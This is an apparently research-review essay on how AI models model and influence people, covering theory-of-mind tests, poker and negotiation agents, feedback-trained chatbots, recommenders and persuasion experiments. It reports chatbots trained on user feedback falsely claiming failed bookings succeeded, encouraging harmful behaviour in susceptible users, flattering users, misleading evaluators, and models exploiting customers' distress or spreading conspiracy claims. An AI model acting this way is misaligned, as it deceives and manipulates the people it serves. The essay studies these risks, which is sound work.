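The selection of tasks probably exaggerates the gap between belief-question accuracy and task completion on the hard set. An AI agent wrote the tasks using earlier ones as examples, and for the hard set 90% of the examples were tasks that strong models had failed. This lowers the completion rate without making the belief questions harder. On the standard set, where 80% of the examples were failed tasks, Gemini-Pro's completion rate was higher than its accuracy on the belief questions. An agent can therefore know what a teammate believes and fail to use it, or act correctly without being able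 to say what the teammate believes. The share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts is always a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that each model attempted about 40 tasks per set rather than all 150.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a much simpler test around Schelling points, which are choices that people settle on without communicating because those choices stand out. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. With a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know:

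- If both know both professions, they should pick "stitches", which suits a tailor and a surgeon.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows only that the other player has this information, they should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

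Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the others did so in only 20–30% of games in the second situation, usually because the player who knew more ignored the other's lack of knowledge. In the third situation, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. This suggests that the model can reason about another player's knowledge but doesn't reliably do so unprompted.

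In the third situation, "stitches" could be a reasonable answer as well as "bicycle", because a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon. That doesn't excuse most of the failures, though, because the player typically picked the word for its own profession. The test had only ten scenarios, which Gemini 3.1 Pro itself wrote, and no human players for comparison. Both this study and EnactToM used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

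### Notes on poker opponents

Longer games give a model time to learn about a particular opponent. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of Texas Hold'em against one another, and repeated this 20 times. In half the sessions, the agents could keep a file of notes from hand to hand. They also received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

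Bluffs that relied on a particular opponent's tendency to fold occurred in 18.2% of hands with notes and advice, 11.6% with notes alone, and 0% without notes. Ordinary bluffs occurred in 14–25% of hands in every condition. One agent noted that a player called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", later raised three times in a row with a weak hand, and got its opponent to fold.

The agents' weights did not change during the experiment, so anything they knew about reading opponents came from pretraining and the later training that made Claude an assistant, not from a reward for winning at poker. The study shows what a model trained this way can do when given a place to record its observations.

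The contrast between 18.2% and 0 is weak evidence. Lin and Hou had Claude rate how well the agents modelled their opponents by reading the agents' notes, and GPT-4o largely agreed with its ratings. But they had forbidden the agents without memory to write files, so those agents were bound to get the lowest rating whatever they had worked out during play. A targeted bluff is also hard to tell from an ordinary one when no note explains it. Agents without strategy advice were still told to track their opponents, which weakens the paper's claim that the behaviour appeared without prompting.

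The agents' play provides better evidence. Agents with notes followed a standard chart of opening moves 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents that had advice but no notes. This suggests that the notes changed the agents' decisions, but not that the decisions improved. All three players at a table had the same setup, so the experiment couldn't show whether keeping notes wins chips.

The notes were not very accurate either. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% matched the direction in which the opponent's play differed from the average, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. More emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who differed more from the average (correlation 0.36). There may have been little to discover, since every player was the same model and differed from the others mainly by chance.

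### Reading a negotiating partner

Negotiation makes it easier to check what an agent understands about its partner, because researchers can set the partner's priorities in advance. In *Mind or Message?* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), agents from two families of language model bargained over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each side had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. Two issues allowed trades that left both sides better off, and on one issue both sides wanted the same thing.

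The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but they missed the best outcome on the shared issue in 76.6% of their deals. A random choice among the packages acceptable to both sides would have missed it about 75% of the time. In their deals, the agents gave up an average of 20.5% of the total points available, only slightly better than the 24.1% for random acceptable packages.

The researchers then gave a model the transcripts and asked what the other side cared about most. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a limited understanding of the partner's goals, level 2 on the five-level scale. Some of the agents were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, which may have made the task harder.

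To test whether the model was projecting its own preferences onto others, Li and colleagues gave it its own table of points and had it read the same transcripts as an outsider. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, 51.6% when they were opposed, and 53.8% with its original table. Most of the 15-point difference therefore comes from the model being more accurate when it shared the negotiator's priorities. Testing a model only on partners who share its priorities will overstate how well it can identify what others want.

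Li and colleagues also found that an agent correctly predicted what its partner believed about it 72.5% of the time, though those beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than they follow what their partner is thinking. But a single model answered all these questions, including the ones put to the partner, so it was in effect predicting its own answers, which it could do well without understanding anyone else.

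This audit involved no training, and Li and colleagues do not name the models. Its main finding matches that of the poker study, that fluent play and confident descriptions of another player are poor evidence of an accurate model of that player. The negotiators clearly beat chance, however, perhaps because their partners had real differences to find and talked about what they wanted.

### Rewarding models for winning games

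Reinforcement learning on game results might still teach a language model to read other players better, as it taught AlphaExploitem to adapt to flawed poker programs. The experiments with small agents suggest this should happen when opponents vary and their differences affect the outcome, and a language model has a head start from pretraining.

Published gains from training language models on narrow tasks are often in skills other than modeling other agents. *MARO* (2026) trained language models on social interaction and found improvements of about 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points in mathematics and in following instructions. Complex social settings brought larger gains than simple ones. These results suggest that practice with other agents can improve general reasoning, but better mathematics scores don't show that a model has become better at tracking what other players want or know. *Reasoning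 or Pattern Exploitation?* raises the possibility that the internal changes from training on board games have little to do with a model's decisions.

A convincing test would train two models on wins and losses, one against varied opponents and the other against a single opponent, then have both play a different game with unfamiliar players. Researchers could also ask each model about its opponent's aims, and hide the history of play to see whether the model used it. Without the model trained against a single opponent for comparison, better results might only reflect more practice with the rules.

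In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in three Overcooked kitchens, where it averaged 94.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. The average rose by 23 points, to 117.7, when the researchers let it see its partner's actual intentions and next action. Neither pretraining nor later training had led the model to work out its partner's plans for itself.

Sivakumaran and colleagues recovered about half of that difference with a training method that used no game reward. At each step, the agent had to produce ten lists of numbers that summarised what its partner was about to think. Training compared them with summaries taken from the partner's actual reasoning, and penalised the agent by

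L = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(ẑ_k, z_k)

where ẑ_k is the agent's k-th list, z_k is the corresponding list from the partner, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The average score in the kitchens rose to 106.7. The trained agent also improved by 17.3 points when paired with GPT-5.4, which it had never met in training, and it answered questions about its partner's beliefs and goals more accurately. The method requires access to the partner's private reasoning during training, which is possible with a copy of the model but not with a person.

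Like ToMnet, this system was designed to model others, so the result doesn't show what a language model would learn about its partner from reward for soup alone.

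## Training on approval, clicks and sales

In most of the training described so far, people and other agents affected the reward only through what they did in a game or task. A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups has an equally simple objective, to get approval, but its reward is a person's reaction. Anything the model learns about what pleases, reassures or fools people can raise its score directly.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a language model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training favours answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters may be paid annotators or the product's own users. The model usually has little information about an annotator, but a user may have spent an hour describing their life to it.

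### How a thumbs-up can reward telling people apart

People differ in what they approve of. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that in about 10% of the discussions it covers, users expressed positive feelings about ChatGPT's flattery or similar habits. Other users complained that they could no longer trust ChatGPT's feedback.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of users are susceptible to flattery. They approve of 90% of flattering replies and 30% of frank ones. Everyone else approves of 30% of flattering replies and 60% of frank ones. Per 100 conversations, a chatbot would then earn:

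- 59.4 thumbs-ups if it is always frank
- 31.2 if it always flatters
- 60.6 if it flatters only the susceptible users

A chatbot gains from flattery only if more than a third of users are susceptible, unless it can tell users apart, in which case it gains however few are susceptible. The extra 1.2 thumbs-ups are the value of knowing the user's type, calculated the same way as the value of knowing a partner's strengths in the soup kitchen.

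Training can arrive at this policy without anyone intending it:

1. The model's replies vary, so some are more flattering than others.
2. Susceptible users approve of the flattering replies more often.
3. Training makes those replies more likely in similar conversations.
4. If something in the conversation separates the two groups, the model can flatter one without losing the other's approval.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

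*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Training then made the replies in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those in the bottom sixteenth less likely. This selection can magnify a small group's influence. If 2% of users gave all the highest ratings, they would supply almost a third of the positive examples.

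In the first experiments, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. In one setting, a booking tool always failed, and users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to drink, gamble or steal, and it learned to encourage them. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

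Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot saw notes about each user that implied either that the user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

The notes made this fairly easy, because the model had already learned what "gullible" means in pretraining. Follow-up tests, in which half the users were susceptible, removed that help. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

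In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

The colour test is the clearest evidence in this area that reward alone can teach a model something new about the people it deals with. The researchers invented the link between liking red and rewarding bad advice, so the model could not have learned it from human text. It learned a single association between a cue and a tactic, which is level 1 on the five-level scale. The tactics themselves were probably not new, since a model trained on a great deal of human writing can already encourage a gambler.

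The researchers instructed the simulated users to be susceptible, so the experiments show the effects of training with such users, but not how many real people would behave like them. The researchers also describe some of the settings as unrealistic, including the booking tool that never works.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change in the trained models.

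### When the rater cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate the trained models on two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program.

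Training made people approve of the models' work more often, but barely improved its correctness. The last column covers cases that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% |
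| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the reading model fabricated more convincing quotations and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later undermined the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded plausible.

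The critics repeated the training with general user preferences, using complete stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so that pattern also depended on something other than the missing text.

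They did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, though they found that the code had also shortened about 30% of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues' figures still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The reading models were trained without the full story, so they had little to learn except how to sound right. With the full story and the same objective, being right was the easier way to earn reward.

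Carroll also co-wrote the 2024 study of simulated users, which had cited Wen and colleagues' human evaluations to support its own results. Carroll and the other critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far standard training on annotators' judgements leads models to act on that incentive.

Neither task required a model of any particular person. The model had no information about the individual evaluators, so it could learn only what works on average, which is level 0. In the programming task, no person supplied the reward during training. A program optimised to pass simple tests will tend to pass the simple tests that people write, whether or not the model represents anything about people.

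### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each read two competing messages and chose one. The basic method taught the models to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. A second method also taught them to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

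Both methods helped the models win, usually by a few percentage points. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. Each cell gives the percentage of messages with that content before training, after the basic method and after the method that added predicting thoughts:

| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9, 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7, 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0, 24.5, 25.0 |
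| Elections: disinformation | 5.7, 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1, 6.4, 6.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7, 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8, 6.6, 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 |

Most of the rates rose, but from low starting points. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated measurements.

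When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

In one test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. This shows that the gain in appeal carried over to people, but not that false claims caused it. El and Zou point out that real customers can also draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller for inventing things, which would weaken the incentive to do so.

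The method that explicitly trained the seller to predict its audience's thoughts is the most relevant to opponent modelling. In direct contests it beat the basic method by only 0.2 percentage points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. The seller never knew who was reading, so it couldn't adapt its message to an individual. Knowing how audiences think in general seems to have added little to knowing which messages win, although the small models may also not have learned to predict thoughts well.

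### Feedback from real users

Users of Meta's chatbot attach a heart to about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these hearts, which turned a sparse signal into a score for every reply. They then trained versions of a Llama model on scores for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart score no weight, a little weight or more weight.

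In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the two weighted versions received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the unweighted one. The larger increase raised the share of messages that received a heart from about 0.10% to 0.13%. The models became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

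The models also said goodbye more often. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

The chatbot had evidently learned from users' reactions, since its earlier training had not led it to say goodbye so often. It had learned when hearts appear, but there was no sign that it understood why people give them. The reward model's input included up to ten earlier turns of a conversation, so training on its scores could in principle have led the chatbot to treat different people differently. Han and colleagues did not test whether it did.

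A similar signal contributed to a more public failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

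Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in a small trial liked it. This is strong evidence that flattery can win approval from real people, but weaker evidence about what caused the flattery, since OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how much each contributed. It also does not show that the model singled out susceptible users. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.

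More recent work suggests that people's judgements do not always favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in three collections of human preferences. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

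The difference depended on who judged the answers. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Two models trained to give the preferred answer could therefore learn opposite lessons about agreeing with people who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data before training.

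### Using what the model already has

Some experiments involve no new training, so they test abilities the models already have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a fixed message from a user, with or without a profile of that user. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different user also raised the rate, so part of the effect came from social context rather than knowledge of the person asking.

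*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would exploit a customer's weaknesses. The researchers first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then told the model to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer short of money must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. With no instruction, the model always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it did so and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

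The researchers compared messages that disclosed a difficulty with otherwise similar messages that stated the opposite. Across nine open models, the instruction increased how often the models used the customer's situation as pressure. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who were not, and 6.7 points larger for customers in distress than for those who were not. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less of this pressure than those who said they knew a lot.

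Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the option they were told to, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. The customers were scripted, so the study measured what the models tried, not whether it would have worked. But it shows that most of these models could already use a person's disclosed difficulty to pressure them. A reward for sales would only have to make the models more likely to use that ability, not teach it from nothing. The models had all been through several stages of training, so the experiment can't show which stage produced the ability.

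### Clicks and changing tastes

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, can start with no knowledge of people. A simple one gives every user and every item a list of numbers, fitted to past clicks, and predicts a click from how well the two lists match. It has only statistical information about people, but it could still get more clicks by changing what they like.

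Suppose a user clicks on 30% of calm videos and 20% of angry ones, but the rate for angry videos rises to 40% after the user has seen 20 of them. Over 100 recommendations, showing only calm videos gets 30 clicks, while showing only angry ones gets 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 36. A system that maximises its total clicks can learn to show angry videos from the start. It needs only a record of how click rates change with what people have already seen, and no information about their beliefs or emotions.

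Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies, by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll and others, as evidence that recommenders trained on feedback have an incentive to influence people in harmful ways. Those studies used simulated users, so their results depend on assumptions about how tastes change.

How much this applies to real systems depends partly on how far ahead they plan. In the example, a system that maximises only the next click would show calm videos, because it gains nothing from changing a viewer's taste to get more clicks later. Some researchers therefore expect the worst manipulation from systems that optimise over long periods. When Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. Their main results also show that short-sighted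 training does not prevent every kind of manipulation, since a lie about a booking can improve the next rating.

A short-sighted recommender may still change tastes by accident, if people come to like whatever it keeps showing them. Rising clicks don't show whether this has happened, because they would also rise if the system were getting better at finding what people already liked. To tell which, researchers could give a second group recommendations that did not depend on their clicks, then offer both groups the same selection and see whether their choices had diverged.

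## How far persuading people depends on modelling them

Most of the reward in the experiments on approval and sales came from simulated people, so it remains unclear what it takes to persuade real ones. Experiments with human participants can test the last premise of the argument that simplicity protects, which is that an agent without a model of people cannot manipulate them. "A model of people" can mean two things here. A persuader may know what convinces most listeners, which supports a fixed way of talking to everyone and is level 0 on the five-level scale. Or it may know what a particular listener wants, believes and has not yet heard, which belongs to the higher levels.

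### How researchers measure persuasion

In the standard design, each participant first rates their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random to a conversation with a persuader or to a control conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards they rate the statement again, and

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

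Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a clear difference afterwards comes from the conversation. If the averages are then 62 and 52, the average effect is 10 points. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the participants may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

Researchers also can't tell from a 10-point effect what the persuader knew about its listeners. To find out, they have to give some persuaders more information than others, or choose a listener whom only a well-informed persuader can convince.

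### Facts about the listener and facts about the subject

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied the information on a large scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others learned from earlier conversations that came with these details and nine more facts about the participant, such as age and party. In a third version, a separate network used the same details to choose between possible replies. The table compares personalisation with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

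| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations, open models | 0.26 (may be chance) |
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |

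No form of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to use facts raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Two of the other strategies depend heavily on the listener. Moral reframing puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

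The persuasion reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Optimising for this simple objective also led the open models to make more factual claims.

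The 0.43 points measure only the effect of knowing things about the listener in advance. Every model also read the listener's replies, and the reward model took the whole conversation into account. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. Answering the listener's particular doubts may explain some of that difference, although a conversation also has room for more facts. A profile of the listener therefore added little in this study, but responding to the listener's replies may have added more.

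### Competing with expert persuaders

Experienced human persuaders should be good at reading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that skill could beat an AI model's supply of facts. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Both groups competed for cash prizes.

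The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 more than the canvassers, and 8.2 more than ordinary members of the public. None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI average.

Speed and volume explain much of the AI systems' advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them. When an AI had to write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

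Shorter replies leave less room both for facts and for responding to the listener. Participants who talked to the slowed-down AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for its arguments and for how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for how well understood they felt. The restriction therefore mainly, but not only, reduced information. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, but the persuaders had chosen their own approach, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

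A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude was instructed to use the same strategy with everybody, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

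Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) instead compared models with standard campaign advertisements. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, seven leading models were more persuasive than the advertisements overall, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

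### From argument to manipulation

Manipulation, unlike honest argument, bypasses or exploits the listener's reasoning. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that there is often no sharp boundary between the two, as when someone mentions only the facts that suit them.

The political experiments mostly concern argument, but they come close to that boundary. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, how much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (correlation 0.05).

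Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deception directly. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The model had permission to lie in three of the experiments. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. There was no group without a persuasive conversation, so each figure is the change in belief from before to after, on a 100-point scale:

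| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The model misled people about as effectively as it corrected them until the researchers told it to be accurate. Even then it could mislead, because true statements can support a false conclusion if the speaker leaves out context. This tactic, called paltering, is hard to catch by checking claims one at a time. With the standard model, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points.

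Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy also rated the AI's arguments as stronger than did those who heard the case against it. But their belief in the conspiracy fell below its starting level in a follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims.

This is much better evidence about manipulation than the policy debates provide, and it again suggests that persuasion depends on general knowledge of people. The model argued about a theory the participant had named, but it exploited a weakness nearly everyone has, since few people can check a stream of claims while they are talking. Models that could change people's beliefs also didn't always argue the side they were told to. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

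### Hiding the attempt

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a chatbot that raised it without warning. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version that argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Others used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

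The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If a $1,500 monthly payment had been on the ballot, these shifts would have changed the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had heard the chatbot mention basic income, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the home page. The share then rose to 60%. But people whose conversations gave the topic more chances to come up weren't persuaded more, and the estimated effect on those who did hear the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically used 54 words per conversation on the subject, compared with 212 in the open discussion.

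Knowing about the user didn't make up for this. The chatbot could be set up using a summary of preferences that participants brought from the AI they already used, and they had a month to get used to it. But its instructions allowed at most one passing mention per relevant conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot could achieve by working on a user's worries for eight weeks. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

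In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the strong results from studies have not carried over to the real world. Velez and colleagues' experiment suggests that a company or campaign might struggle to persuade people with a chatbot because people rarely give one several minutes to argue about politics, and it cannot make them do so.

### When the right message depends on the person

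In the game MindGames, from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), a persuader knows all the effects of three proposals and has to get a target, who knows only some of those effects, to choose a particular proposal. The persuader can't use much the same facts with every target, as they could in a policy debate.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, on the regulation of language models, but the target currently prefers C. The target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader can win the target over by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader also reveals that B speeds up development and increases trust, the target picks B. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, and which ones depends on what this target knows and wants.

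Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, compared people with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences. In the others, it had to ask or infer them. The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and followed its assigned preferences strictly. Human targets then took its place, first with assigned preferences and later with their own. The figures show how often the persuader got its way:

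| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than revealing facts at random, which would persuade the program in at most about 10% of games. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. With human targets who had assigned preferences, it asked less than one question every two games and still persuaded them about half the time. The same conversations would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games.

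Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states. The results support that for o3, but human targets may volunteer what they want, which gives the persuader some of the information it failed to seek. They could also agree to the persuader's choice when two proposals looked equally good to them, whereas the programmed target always stuck with its first preference. In the games with assigned preferences, people never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. Much of o3's success in those games may have come from cooperative listeners rather than trickery.

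The samples were also small. The researchers had to exclude many games because human targets' first choices didn't match their preferences, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. Models released since o3 may be better at getting information out of the program.

Of these targets, the program still comes closest to one that only a persuader with a good model of it can manipulate. It would choose B if it knew everything, so the persuader wins by hiding facts that matter to it. Seeing the target's mind raised o3's success from 6% to 65%. Personal information probably helped so little in the political experiments because an extra fact rarely made a message less persuasive. This fits the rule that knowing a partner's type has no value when the same action is best with everyone.

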